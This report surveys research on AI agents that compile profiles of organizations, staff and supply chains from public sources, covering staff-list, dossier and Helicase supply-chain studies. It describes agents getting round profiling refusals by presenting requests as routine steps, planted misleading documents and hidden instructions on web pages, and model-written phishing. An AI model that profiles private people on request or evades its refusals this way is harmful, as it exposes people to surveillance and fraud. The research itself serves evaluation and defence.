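# How well AI agents can research organizations and infrastructure from public sources

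## What it means for an AI agent to research an organization

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is information that anyone may lawfully obtain, together with the conclusions people draw from it. Journalists, investors, sales teams, police forces and intelligence services have long used it to learn things about organizations, such as who runs a company, where its plants are and which firms supply it. The work is slow by hand because the facts are scattered across many documents. Since about 2025, AI systems that search and read the web have done a growing share of the reading. They usually produce an organization profile, a structured account of an organization's people, structure, sites, suppliers and customers. How accurate these profiles are, and whether anyone could act on them, has to be tested.

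### From a chatbot to an agent

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A chatbot without access to other sources answers only from what the model learned in training. Its knowledge stops at the date of the training data and is likely to be best for organizations that many people have written about. Its answers also come without a document that a reader could check. This may be enough for questions about a famous carmaker, but the model may have learned nothing about a firm with sixty employees and still produce a fluent reply.

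A language-model agent is a language model that works toward a goal in repeated steps, choosing tools such as web search and using each result to decide the next step. Yu (2026), in *Deep Research of Deep Research*, describes the mechanism as a loop of thought, action and observation. The software around the model passes it the user's question. If the model's output contains a request for a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. This repeats until a stopping condition is met. The model itself does not change between calls, but the results added to its input allow the agent to report on a company that appears nowhere in its training data.

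A deep research agent is an AI agent that searches and reads many web pages and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer one. The survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025) distinguishes these newer systems from simpler ones by their ability to plan as they go and change the plan when a result calls for it. Simpler systems also fetch documents before they answer, or run searches in an order that a programmer fixed beforehand.

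### The research loop, with an invented company

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop more exactly. At every step the agent has a research state, which contains its current plan, the evidence so far and its working notes. It picks one of five actions (plan, search, read, analyze, synthesize) and updates the state with the output. The agent writes the final report from the last state, so a page it read but never noted down is likely to be missing from the report, and a mistake in the notes can end up in it.

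Suppose a glassworks wants to sell jars to Tarn & Loveday, an invented jam maker, and asks an agent where the company makes its jam, who supplies its jars now, and who would decide whether to switch suppliers. The agent plans separate searches for these questions and starts with the company registry, where a note in the latest accounts mentions the purchase of a second kitchen in the town of Kelby. It records the website, the document and the date. Then it checks what is missing. It still hasn't found the jar supplier, and a search for the company's name and "jars" returns only recipes.

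So the agent starts from the supplier's side and looks for glassmakers. A trade magazine reports that one of them has a new customer, an unnamed jam producer in Kelby. The magazine and the accounts answer the question only when combined, and only if Kelby has just one jam producer, which takes another search to establish. Researchers call this a multi-hop question, one whose answer requires linking facts from several sources. The jar supplier's name was low-visibility information, meaning that it was public but only implied by other facts. A job advertisement for a packaging buyer shows that the buyer reports to the head of operations. The agent then looks for the date the current jar contract ends, finds nothing, and stops with that point marked as open.

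Agents are weak at deciding when to stop searching. The definition of a deep research agent in *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark of such agents, includes a budget of tool calls and time, and requires that the report's claims trace back to evidence the agent retrieved. An agent can meet both requirements and still stop too soon. *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training search agents, lists ending the search prematurely and overlooking important evidence among the known failures. If the agent had stopped at the recipes, the glassworks would have received a well-cited profile without the fact it most wanted.

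### What public sources show and leave out

Organizations publish information mostly because the law requires it or because they want something, such as staff, customers or investors. Legally required company registrations typically give directors and a registered address, and in some countries owners and accounts as well. Listed companies must file much more, including their main sites and the risks they see in their own business, but most private companies in the United States publish no accounts. The law also requires public bodies to announce what they want to buy and often who won the contract, so a firm that sells to governments is easier to study than one that sells only to other firms.

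Job advertisements have to describe the work to attract the right applicants, so they may reveal the software in use, the machines on the floor, the shift pattern and the manager in charge. However, they describe a post the employer hopes to fill, which may not exist. Trade press covers new plants, appointments and supply deals, but mostly those that someone wanted to announce. Staff pages give names and titles, but go out of date without notice.

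Organizations tend to keep private what neither law nor self-interest leads them to publish. Even where a listed company must file a contract, it can often black out sensitive terms such as prices. Informal authority is harder still to find. If the retired founder of Tarn & Loveday must still approve every jar, no registry entry will show it, and the head of operations named in the advertisement is the wrong person to persuade. Routines, such as who covers for whom or which rule everybody ignores in the busy season, are rarely written down. Yet these details make up much of operational institutional knowledge, meaning knowledge of an organization good enough to act on: who decides, what depends on what, and how the organization will respond. An agent can infer some of it, for instance from a job that the company advertises every six months, but the inference remains a guess until someone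 checks it.

### Four steps from documents to results

An agent researching an organization might do four things: find single facts, assemble them into a profile, judge which facts matter, and act on them successfully. A tester can quickly score a single fact as right or wrong. A profile can be accurate but incomplete, as when it lists only ten of forty suppliers, so the tester needs to know what is missing as well as what is false. Benchmarks of supply relationships, such as the Helicase study, face this difficulty. Judgments of importance have no ordinary answer key, so testing them takes an expert's opinion or knowledge of later events. Success in acting can be measured only by real outcomes, such as whether a glassworks wins an order, which also depend on how other people react to what the agent does.

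A high score for recalling facts does not necessarily indicate good judgment. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, compares two cybersecurity tests. On 2,000 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 91.25%, while human experts averaged 72.24%. The other test was based on the daily work of threat analysts: sorting 488 articles, searching more deeply from 55 web addresses, and drafting a report. Models sorted the articles adequately but did worse at the deeper search, and the analysts found none of their reports on complex attacks acceptable. The models included GPT-4-class systems, which newer ones have since overtaken, so the results do not show the limits of current models.

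### Why the question bears on AI safety

Some proposals would make AI systems safer by leaving certain knowledge out of them. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, called for more work on systems built without models of people, since deceiving or manipulating people is much easier with a good model of their psychology. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes withholding documents about a model's own workings and about countermeasures against misaligned systems. Knowledge of institutions is a natural candidate for the same treatment, since a system that does not know who approves a payment or which office monitors a network has less to plan with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, though costly and prone to error. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025),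 in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch without text on dual-use biology, and the models stayed largely ignorant of it even through 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the subject. But the same models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and a search tool puts such passages in the prompt. Keeping an institution out of the training data therefore gives fairly little protection if an agent can learn about it from public pages in an afternoon.

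### What good evidence needs

Testing an agent's research requires ground truth, the verified answer against which the tester scores the output. Citations can't replace it, as the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows. They gave a set of research tasks to Google's Gemini Deep Research and to two open-source agent systems, each run with three different models, and added one document arguing for a false conclusion to the material the agents could retrieve. No report adopted the conclusion without the document, but 54.7% did on average with it. Five models, including all three used in the open-source agents, had judged every such document misleading when asked only to check it, yet those three accepted the claims during a long investigation. The standard test document imitated a paper from an authoritative institution, so the figure describes a hard case, not the average web page. But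 an out-of-date directory entry also looks respectable, and a profile that repeats its errors will still cite a real source.

Ground truth about an organization is hard to obtain. The organization's own records are the best source but are seldom available. Commercial databases have gaps, and an accurate staff list may be out of date within three months.

A human baseline, the result people achieve on the same task, matters because people can also read the public documents themselves. O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote that a model adds little where a search tool is available, since a person could use the tool directly. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), O'Brien retracted the footnote as "over-indexing on the chatbot era of Summer 2025", having since seen how much a fleet of agents speeds up work he already knows how to do. This is one researcher's experience with coding experiments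 and doesn't establish how much agents help with company research, but it suggests comparing the same person's speed and quality with and without an agent. Comparisons with professional investigators, which exist for staff lists and dossiers, address the related question of whether an agent could replace the expert.

The cost of a profile limits how many organizations people can research with an agent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, Anthropic's research agent sends out several sub-agents to search in parallel and uses about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) as an ordinary chat. An agent that produces an accurate profile for a thousand dollars is practical for studying one chosen company, while one that does so for a dollar is practical for studying a whole industry.

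The last requirement, and the easiest for testers to forget, is to separate what the agent found from what the model already knew. An agent that names the head of a famous company may have read the name or remembered it, and a citation added afterwards does not show which. *Deep Ignorance* has a usable design for testing this. It used a model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from biology abstracts, hard for a non-expert alone but trivial with the abstract at hand, and then asked them both "closed-book" (without the abstract) and "open-book" (with it). Testers could do the same for organizations by running every question with the search tool off and then on. They can also ask about events later than the training data, or about invented organizations. However, the biology test supplied the right passage, and its models had only 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.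 Finding the passage is a separate skill, and for an obscure company it may take most of the effort.

### How much of the published work measures anything

Research on AI for OSINT is weak when measured against these requirements. Palmieri and colleagues gathered 74 studies, counted 37 of them as core, and coded 48 in full. More than twenty identify hallucination (false or unsupported statements) as a main concern. Only one of the 48, a 2025 bachelor's thesis, reports a hallucination rate for a system doing OSINT. The thesis ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a private, curated collection of documents and reported a rate of 4%, with 11% of tasks left unfinished. The survey treats the 4% as a lower bound reached under favourable conditions, which seems right, since outsiders cannot repeat the test and the open web is not curated.

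The research on agents is no stronger than the rest. Of the four papers on agentic systems, two report figures on private task sets, one describes an elaborate design but gives no figures, and one argues for human checkpoints but doesn't test whether reviewers catch errors there. No later study adopted the measures any of them proposed. Fourteen studies deal mainly with collecting information and twelve with analyzing it, but only six with verifying it, the stage at which errors such as a wrong supplier or a departed manager would be found.

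The survey's lead author co-wrote one of the four, *A Framework for Embedding Generative and Agentic AI in Open Source Intelligence* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2025), which illustrates the pattern. The paper proposes an agent that chooses among OSINT tools, describes the design as reproducible, and reports better coverage, accuracy and speed than conventional methods in a trial case about locating missing persons. The survey ranks this work among the most complete demonstrations in the field, but acknowledges that the test tasks are undisclosed and that nobody can replicate the results.

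The survey selected its studies by judgment and used a single screener, and 14 of its 74 studies concern unrelated subjects such as quantum computing and surgery, so its counts don't estimate shares across the whole field. Its finding that measurement is scarce is more reliable, because the coding is published study by study and one overlooked paper would not change the picture much. The larger limitation for this report is that the survey's nine areas of application include threat intelligence, social media and the dark web, but not the profiling of organizations.

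## Personnel: staff lists and dossiers compared with human investigators

An organization's staff leave public traces beyond what the organization files or announces. They post job histories, give talks and win prizes, and their employers, relatives and old classmates publish things about them without asking. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tested how well AI agents collect these traces. The agents compiled contact lists in the first tests and dossiers of more than 12,000 words in the most recent. The earliest of the main tests started with an organization's name, and the later ones with a person's.

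### Staff lists from a university's name

Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) at KAIST in South Korea, in *When LLMs Go Online*, gave language-model agents the name of a university and asked for its computer science professors. They used the top ten universities in the QS world ranking. An agent first listed the professors' names and then looked up each person's email address, phone number, office address and personal web page. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, all current in July 2024. Newer models have long since overtaken them, so the study, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, is now mainly a historical baseline. Its design is still useful because the team ran the task with no web access, with search results only, and with the ability to open pages and follow links.

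The version that opened web pages was best at finding details. With GPT-4o it named 570 professors and found a correct email address for 95.9% of them, an office for 91.2%, a web page for 77.7% and a phone number for 71.4%. With Claude it named 612 and did better on web pages (92.0%) but worse on phone numbers (62.4%). The study's headline figure of 535.6 items is Claude's average across the five kinds of detail, so Claude collected about 2,680 items in total. GPT-4o's average was 497.4. Gemini refused to collect anything and warned of harassment and security risks.

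These percentages overstate the agents' performance. The researchers queried the model five times for each detail and counted a success if any one answer matched what was online, but someone using the list would not know which of the five answers to trust. The percentages also cover only the professors an agent had already named, though a side result of the study gives a rough idea of how many it missed. Without web access, Claude produced 1,384 names, of which 795 were correct. At least 795 such professors therefore existed, and the 612 that Claude found through the web were at most 77% of them. The list made through the web thus had mostly correct details but lacked roughly one professor in four, perhaps more. The list from memory had more correct names, but 43% of its entries were wrong. It also depended on the fame of the ten departments, and few employers are as well known.

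The team then asked for the names of the students in 50 of these professors' laboratories, and checked the answers against the lists on the professors' own web pages. Only the agents that could open web pages managed this. Claude's precision (the share of its names that were right) and recall (the share of the right names that it found) both exceeded 0.9, although it returned no list for 10% of the professors' sites. When it was unclear whether a page would lead to a student list, GPT-4o kept looking, while Claude tended to stop and report that there was none. Stopping early would do more damage in research on an ordinary company, because few companies publish a complete list that would show which names were missing.

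Kim and colleagues found that collecting one person's details cost 2.2 cents and took 9.1 seconds. But they measured this on the search-only version, which was poor at finding offices and phone numbers. The version with the good accuracy figures presumably cost more.

### Fuller profiles for a few dollars

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems compile whole profiles of people, rather than only contact details. They picked 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference, obtained their consent, and gave each system the person's full name and main affiliation. They compared ordinary chat models, commercial deep research products and their own agent, IcebergExplorer, which records facts about a person and revises the record over up to five rounds of searching. Three doctoral students in computer science did the same task by hand.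 Two annotators then checked every fact and source.

| Who or what searched | Facts per person | Correct | Time per person | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no search | 3.7 | 0% | 4 seconds | 10% |
| GPT-4o, search | 7.6 | 70.6% | 13 seconds | 0% |
| GPT-4o, search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92.4% | 4.6 minutes | 0% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 5.4 | 54.3% | 29 seconds | 0% |
| Meta AI, deep research | 18.1 | 0.7% | 6.9 minutes | 0% |
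| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | none | none | none | 100% |
| IcebergExplorer with Qwen3 | 19.2 | 78.2% | 2.0 minutes | 16.7% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92.4% | 5.3 minutes | 30% |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79.2% | 13.5 minutes | 3.3% |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93.1% | 20.9 minutes | 3.3% |
| Three doctoral students | 15.4 | 100% | 18.2 minutes | none |

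None of the five models that Chen and colleagues ran without search got more than 6.67% of its facts right, so the agents' later findings came from the web and not from training. The software around the model also made a large difference. GPT-4o with only search and reasoning gave nine facts per person, while inside IcebergExplorer it gave seventy at the same accuracy. But Qwen3 gave only nineteen in the same software.

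Chen and colleagues conclude that their agent surpasses human experts. It did find more facts, but the claim is otherwise doubtful. The students were not investigators and had no specific training for this work. The annotators also counted facts at the smallest unit they could verify, which favours a system that records everything over a person who records only what seems worth noting. At the students' pace of about 71 seconds per fact, 96 facts would have taken just under two hours, or longer if the remaining facts were harder to find. The students' fifteen facts were all correct, while the Gemini version's 96 included about seven false ones per person and GPT-4.1's list about twenty-one. A reader would have to find these errors before relying on the profile.

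The price also needs correcting. The abstract reports over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3, but the $3 refers to the runs with Gemini, which took about 21 minutes on average. GPT-4o was accurate and took five minutes, but it refused three times in ten. It is still true, and more important, that a long and mostly correct profile of a researcher cost a few dollars in the spring of 2026, with models that were about a year old.

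A person's institutions and career history are especially relevant to the study of organizations. Averaged over the four base models, IcebergExplorer was right about past and present institutions 90% of the time and about career history (employers, positions and dates) 74% of the time. Gemini got 97% of the career facts right and GPT-4.1 only 50%, although both had access to the same open web.

Chen and colleagues also ran the GPT-4.1 version on 30 volunteers of mixed ages and occupations. It found 68 facts per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers judged 92.3% of the facts about themselves correct. When annotators checked the results for the conference authors, the same model scored 79.2%. The two groups differ, so the comparison is loose, but self-checking could plausibly raise the score, because volunteers can confirm true facts that a stranger cannot verify and may also let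 small mistakes about themselves pass.

### Professional investigators as the human baseline

Doctoral students are a weak substitute for professional investigators, whom Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) hired for *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*. The four researchers, from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and the AI evaluation group METR, start from an idea that American law calls practical obscurity: facts scattered over many public places are in effect private because putting them together takes so much work. They write that "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation." Courts have protected this kind of privacy. In 2014, for instance, the European Union's highest court made Google remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results, although the notice itself was public. Paleka and colleagues argue that agents remove the effort on which this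 protection depends.

Ten months earlier, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers matched pseudonymous accounts to other accounts or to real people. They found up to 68% of the true matches while keeping 90% of their matches correct. The best older method found almost none. According to The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*, their agent also named at least 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interview transcripts. The December study instead starts with a known name and looks for everything else.

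The study's volunteers all gave informed consent, and the work passed an ethics review. The abstract gives the main results, and two press accounts supply sample sizes and prices. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that the agent received a name and enough detail to distinguish the person from others with the same name. It could use social media, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search old data leaks, but no closed government or corporate systems. Anyone can query the leak-search services, which fits the abstract's description of the sources, but it is at least doubtful that stolen data count as lawfully open. A company that wanted to stay within the law might have to do without such data.

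To compare the agent with people, the researchers set 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, covering family, relationships, places of residence and other personal details. Three private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour, could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. In about four hours per case, they answered 55% correctly at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78% when its average budget rose to $70. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could answer. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, gives the same scores and prices. These fit the eighteenfold difference in the paper's abstract, since $284 divided by $16 is 17.75.

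The cost ratio of 18 applies to only one level of performance, at which the agent and the investigators both failed on nearly half the questions. No ratio can be calculated for higher levels because the investigators never reached them. Spending a quarter as much as the investigators, the agent scored 23 percentage points higher.

The result may not hold with other people or more time. The 88 questions concern only seven people, about thirteen questions each, so one volunteer with an unusually public past could move the totals by several points. The conditions also favoured the agent, because the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places, as they normally would, or use some sources that are not available online. Antipov reports that the researchers acknowledge these limits. However, the investigators were free to use AI, which made them harder to beat than unaided investigators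 would have been.

A client using the agent would also have to pay for checking its answers. An investigator has normally judged whether an answer is credible, and part of the $284 pays for that judgment. If the agent's client bought one hour of checking per person at the same $72, the cost would rise from $16 to $88, and the investigator would cost about three times as much as the agent instead of eighteen times. That is still a large saving for a single case, but over thousands of cases the checking brings back the human labour that the agent was supposed to replace, unless the client accepts the errors. An employer vetting a candidate should not accept them, though someone sending fraudulent messages may well do so.

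### What the volunteers could judge

In a separate part of the study, the agent wrote open-ended dossiers on about 140 volunteers. On average, a dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire. They rated accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average and estimated that a person would need 30 hours (median) to produce something comparable. About 80% found at least one fact in their dossier that they thought was extremely hard to find. For one volunteer, the agent had dated two relationships closely enough to reveal "infidelity I thought was well hidden." Another had not expected it to connect her with her father, because neither had ever written publicly about being related.

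The subject of a dossier is the best source of ground truth about their own private life. No registry or database could have confirmed the overlap of the two relationships. But a mark out of ten is a general impression, so 8.2 doesn't mean that 82% of the statements were true. When the researchers had the claims checked one by one for 20 of the volunteers, about 3% were false and another 2% were impossible to settle. Almost 97% of the participants reported at least one mistake, which is compatible with a 3% error rate. If errors occur independently at that rate, a dossier with 115 claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one, and a dossier of 12,800 words has room for far more claims than that.

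The kind of mistake matters as much as the rate. The agent made a harmless mistake when it took a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister. But it also wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating his achievements, a charge he thought could end a career. According to 爱范儿, evaluators considered 13% of the false statements capable of serious harm. That would be about one claim in 250, which a reader who has just confirmed fifty true details could easily miss.

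Mistaking one person for another is worse, because it leads to further errors. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), which compares an agent with human searchers at finding scholars' profile pages, treats those pages as the foundation of a dossier because they establish whom it is about, and a wrong page carries over into every publication and grant listed after it. The evaluation also estimates what each searcher missed by pooling the pages found by the agent and the people, verifying them, and scoring each searcher against the pool. This method can't detect a page that everyone missed. The 88 questions put to the investigators don't have this limitation because the volunteers already knew the answers, which makes the questions a better measure than either the ratings or a count of facts.

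The 30-hour estimate is the least reliable number in the study. It comes from participants, most of whom had presumably never investigated anyone. They were guessing how long a stranger would need to find information that had just startled them. 爱范儿 multiplies the estimate by the investigators' hourly rate and gets about $2,200, compared with $100 for the agent, a ratio of 22. That is close to the ratio of 18, but the agreement adds little support because nobody has timed a professional writing one of these dossiers. The estimate could also be too low, since 12% of the participants doubted that a specialist could compile the material at all.

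Secretly investigating a random sample of the public would be unethical, so all such studies depend on consent, which can skew the sample. People with something serious to hide are likely to decline, which would make the agent look less intrusive than it is. It may also look more capable than it is if people who are at ease online, and have left a lot of information there, are curious enough to accept. About fifty volunteers never finished the questionnaire, perhaps because a thin dossier bored them or a full one upset them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that about half of their main participants were scholars, who publish a lot about themselves, and regard the exposure they measured as a probable upper bound.

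### Refusals, decoys and the withheld agent

Commercial models sometimes refuse to profile people, but inconsistently. In 2024 Gemini refused to collect contact details, while GPT-4o and Claude complied. Chen and colleagues found that, without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of requests and one version of Qwen3 almost 97%. With search on, refusals fell to zero. Google's deep research product rejected every request, yet the same Gemini model inside IcebergExplorer rejected one in thirty. Refusals therefore depended more on the product and the form of the request than on the model. Instructing the model in writing not to profile private individuals made almost no difference, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the agent presenting its requests as routine processing steps. In the December study, 42% of participants thought that AI assistants should usually refuse such work and 14% that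 they should usually help. Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to test models for this misuse before release, as they already do for help with cyberattacks.

Individuals can try to defend themselves with false information. One volunteer in the December study planted small, reversible untruths, such as a wrong birth year and a thank-you to an invented girlfriend. The finished dossier described the pattern as deliberate mild obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, raising the agent's spending by 5%. Chen and colleagues tested fabricated details and hidden instructions on personal pages and found that they blocked almost nothing. By contrast, the planted document in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues succeeded, probably because it looked authoritative and argued for a single conclusion, while the volunteer scattered minor details that contradicted many genuine ones. An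 organization, with more money and an official website to publish on, might deceive an agent more easily than a private person can.

Paleka and colleagues did not publish their agent, because others could misuse it. The February team had also withheld its code and data, and Kim and colleagues released their code with dummy prompts and offer the full version only for legitimate research. Withholding a tool that finds home addresses and affairs is easy to defend, but it prevents outsiders from rerunning the comparison with the investigators or testing the agent on less visible people. Palmieri and colleagues make the same complaint about most research in this field. Chen and colleagues partly confirm the results. They built a different agent from commercial models, and with the best of these it was about as accurate by annotators' count, though it cost less and produced a shallower profile.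 Their result supports the claim that such dossiers are cheap and mostly correct, but the ratio of 18 still rests on one study. It also suggests that keeping the agent's design secret will not stop others from building a similar one for long.

### From a set of people to an organization

Suppose someone wants a dossier on each of the sixty employees of Tarn & Loveday, the invented jam maker. At about $100 per dossier, the agent would cost about $6,000. Investigators working 30 hours per person at $72 an hour would cost about $130,000, which nobody would pay to learn about a jam maker. The cost of investigation has therefore given small, unremarkable firms their own practical obscurity. They lose more of it to agents than famous companies do, because famous companies were always worth an investigator's time.

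The dossiers would probably be thinner than those on the volunteers. In another part of their study, Kim and colleagues had models write phishing emails (messages that trick the reader into clicking a harmful link) to 60 participants, given only their email addresses. At most 12.1% of the academics said that an email contained nothing accurate about them, but among people who worked outside universities the share was as high as 40.7%, even when the model had searched the web. Universities publicize their researchers' current projects and recent publications, while a jam maker has little reason to publicize the work of its packaging buyer.

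Errors also accumulate when an agent researches a group. If an agent is right about a person's institution 90% of the time, as IcebergExplorer was on average, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten members of a department right only 35% of the time. This hardly matters for some purposes, such as sales, where a list with nine correct names out of ten still provides nine people to call. But one wrong entry can spoil an analysis of who could replace whom.

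Knowledge of individuals is enough for some kinds of action, above all for persuading one person. In the phishing test, 26.7% of participants said they would click the link in the most effective general-purpose email, and 46.7% said so for the most effective variant of all. Participants were stating intentions in a survey, knew they were in a study and saw no genuine emails for comparison, so real rates could be quite different. In a milder use, Chen and colleagues generated job suggestions for each of their mixed volunteers, half from IcebergExplorer's findings and half from a weaker system's. The volunteers chose without knowing which system each suggestion came from, and between 73% and 93% of their choices were based on IcebergExplorer's findings, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A headhunter could use such results directly, and state-backed hacking groups that have used language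 models to profile defense staff presumably hope for something similar. *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes*, by Huq and Sancho, makes the strongest claim of this kind, that off-the-shelf AI can turn what people post on LinkedIn into an attack tailored to the target within half an hour. The claim comes from Trend Micro, which employs Huq and Sancho and sells protection against such attacks.

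None of this shows how the jam maker works. A perfect dossier on its retired founder would give his age, house and former posts but not mention his veto over the jars. An agent can find out that two employees went to the same school or once worked for the same firm. Such ties may well matter, but they do not establish who reports to whom, let alone whose objection can stop a purchase. The 88 questions asked about family and home, so a score of 78% on them does not show whether an agent can learn a department's routines.

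However, the December study's method would also work for organizations. A company could volunteer, as the participants did, and its managers could write questions whose answers they know, such as who signs for a new supplier or what happens when the second kitchen shuts down. Investigators and agents could then try to answer the same questions, with the cost of each recorded.

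## Supply relationships: the Helicase study of supply chains

A list of a factory's suppliers shows part of what could stop production, such as a missing chemical or a late delivery of glass, but few firms publish one. In 2026, several research groups tested whether language models can reconstruct supply relationships from websites, search results and company filings. The most ambitious system, Helicase, scored 0.85 out of 1 on the hardest questions in its makers' own test. That score calls for some caution because the makers also chose the rival systems, and because Helicase can assign high confidence to a fact that only one source supports.

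### Why supply links are hard to find

*Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (Pichler, Diem and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 13 billion supply links connect more than 300 million firms, or roughly 43 per firm. No single firm sees much of this network. A carmaker has records of the companies it pays but usually cannot tell who supplies them, so even an insider may not know which mine a battery's lithium came from.

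Tax offices can see more supply relationships than public sources reveal, because many countries collect value-added tax data on sales between firms. Where firms must report every sale, the records cover almost all domestic trade between them. Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues analysed such records in *Firm-level production networks* and found an average of 39 suppliers per firm in Ecuador in 2015 and 38 in Hungary in 2021. The average for 2021 was only 2.4 in FactSet, a leading commercial database that gathers links from filings, websites, press releases and shipping documents. The real gap is probably wider, because FactSet mainly covers large listed companies, and larger firms tend to have more suppliers.

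The supplier count in the Hungarian data also depends heavily on what firms have to report. In 2015, when firms only had to report transactions above roughly $10,000, the average was three suppliers, about a twelfth of the average when smaller purchases were included. American rules leave out even more. Listed companies must report customers that account for at least 10% of their annual revenue, so a glassmaker that sells 2% of its jars to Tarn & Loveday, the invented jam maker, would not have to mention it, even if the jam maker bought all its jars from that glassmaker.

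Outsiders can rarely consult the tax records. An agent therefore has to look for the links that somebody wanted to publish or had to.

### What the SCQA benchmark asks

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Helicase*, present an agent system and a test for it. The test, called Supply Chain Query Assessment (SCQA), has 80 questions about personal care products, food and drink, electronics and cars. The Cambridge team sorted the questions into four groups of twenty by two criteria. The first is whether one document contains the answer (single-hop) or several have to be combined (multi-hop). The second is whether the facts appear in well-known places such as product pages and company filings (high visibility) or only in trade press, sanctions filings and specialist databases (low visibility).

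| | High visibility | Low visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | Does Pantene Pro-V shampoo contain sodium lauryl sulfate? | Who is the main US supplier of potatoes for McDonald's fries? |
| Multi-hop | Which Johnson & Johnson baby products are made in the USA and contain aloe vera? | Which Procter & Gamble hair products contain both panthenol and biotin, and which suppliers do these ingredients share? |

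Annotators compiled the answers from primary sources, and experts in the field then reviewed each one. The answer key for the multi-hop, low-visibility group also includes every company, material and relation that a good answer should contain.

This is a careful way to produce ground truth, but because a question could enter the test only if the annotators had answered it, SCQA contains no public facts that they failed to find. It also excludes private contracts and secret formulas by design. A perfect score would therefore mean that an agent can find what a diligent researcher can find, which is much less than a company's actual list of suppliers.

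### How Helicase works through a question

Helicase stores its findings in a knowledge graph, which represents things as nodes and the relations between them as edges. A node might be a mining company or a shampoo, and an edge might record that one firm supplies another. The graph starts almost empty and grows in rounds.

A planner agent first splits the question into smaller tasks. For each task that needs evidence, search agents send one to ten parallel queries, depending on how hard the task looks. They read web pages, PDF reports, spreadsheets and public social media posts. A language model then compares the results and gives the search an uncertainty score, from near 0 if they report the same facts to near 1 if they contradict each other. Next, reasoning agents combine the findings and decide what to change in the graph. Coding agents enter the changes in a fixed format and check whether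 a company already has a node under a slightly different name.

At the end of each round, the system updates the uncertainty of every fact in the graph. It also measures how closely the latest tasks resemble earlier ones, to detect whether the investigation is repeating itself. The planner then picks new tasks with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty relative to the resources they need. The investigation stops when the average uncertainty has changed by less than 5% in three consecutive rounds, or after ten rounds (twenty for the hardest group). Every agent runs on a version of Qwen3-Next-80B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

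The stopping rule guards against ending a search after one lucky result, a known weakness of research agents. But it covers only facts already in the graph. A supplier that no search has found has no node and adds no uncertainty, so the average uncertainty can settle at a low value while half the suppliers are missing.

### The scores

Where a question has a list of correct answers, wrong items lower an agent's precision and missing items lower its recall. F1 combines the two:

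F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose Tarn & Loveday has forty suppliers and an agent names ten, all of them real. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.25, and its F1 is 0.4. An ordinary average would be 0.625, but F1 stays closer to the lower number, so an agent cannot score well by naming only a few suppliers it is sure of or by naming every firm in the trade. For the hardest group, Long and colleagues combined an F1 for the nodes, weighted 60%, with an F1 for the edges, weighted 40%. An edge counts as correct only if both its ends and the type of relation match the answer key.

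The study compared Helicase with four language models that had no web access and with two simple search agents, ReAct and Tree-of-Thoughts, both running on Qwen3-235B. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using a tool for up to eight steps, while Tree-of-Thoughts follows three lines of reasoning in parallel and merges the answers. ChatGPT 5.5 judged whether answers matched the answer key, and in a manual check of 20 questions it agreed with experts more than 90% of the time.

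| System | Single-hop, high visibility (accuracy) | Multi-hop, high visibility (F1) | Single-hop, low visibility (accuracy) | Multi-hop, low visibility (graph F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no web | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| GLM-5, no web | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no web | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-235B, no web | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| ReAct with Qwen3-235B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
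| Tree-of-Thoughts with Qwen3-235B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Helicase | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

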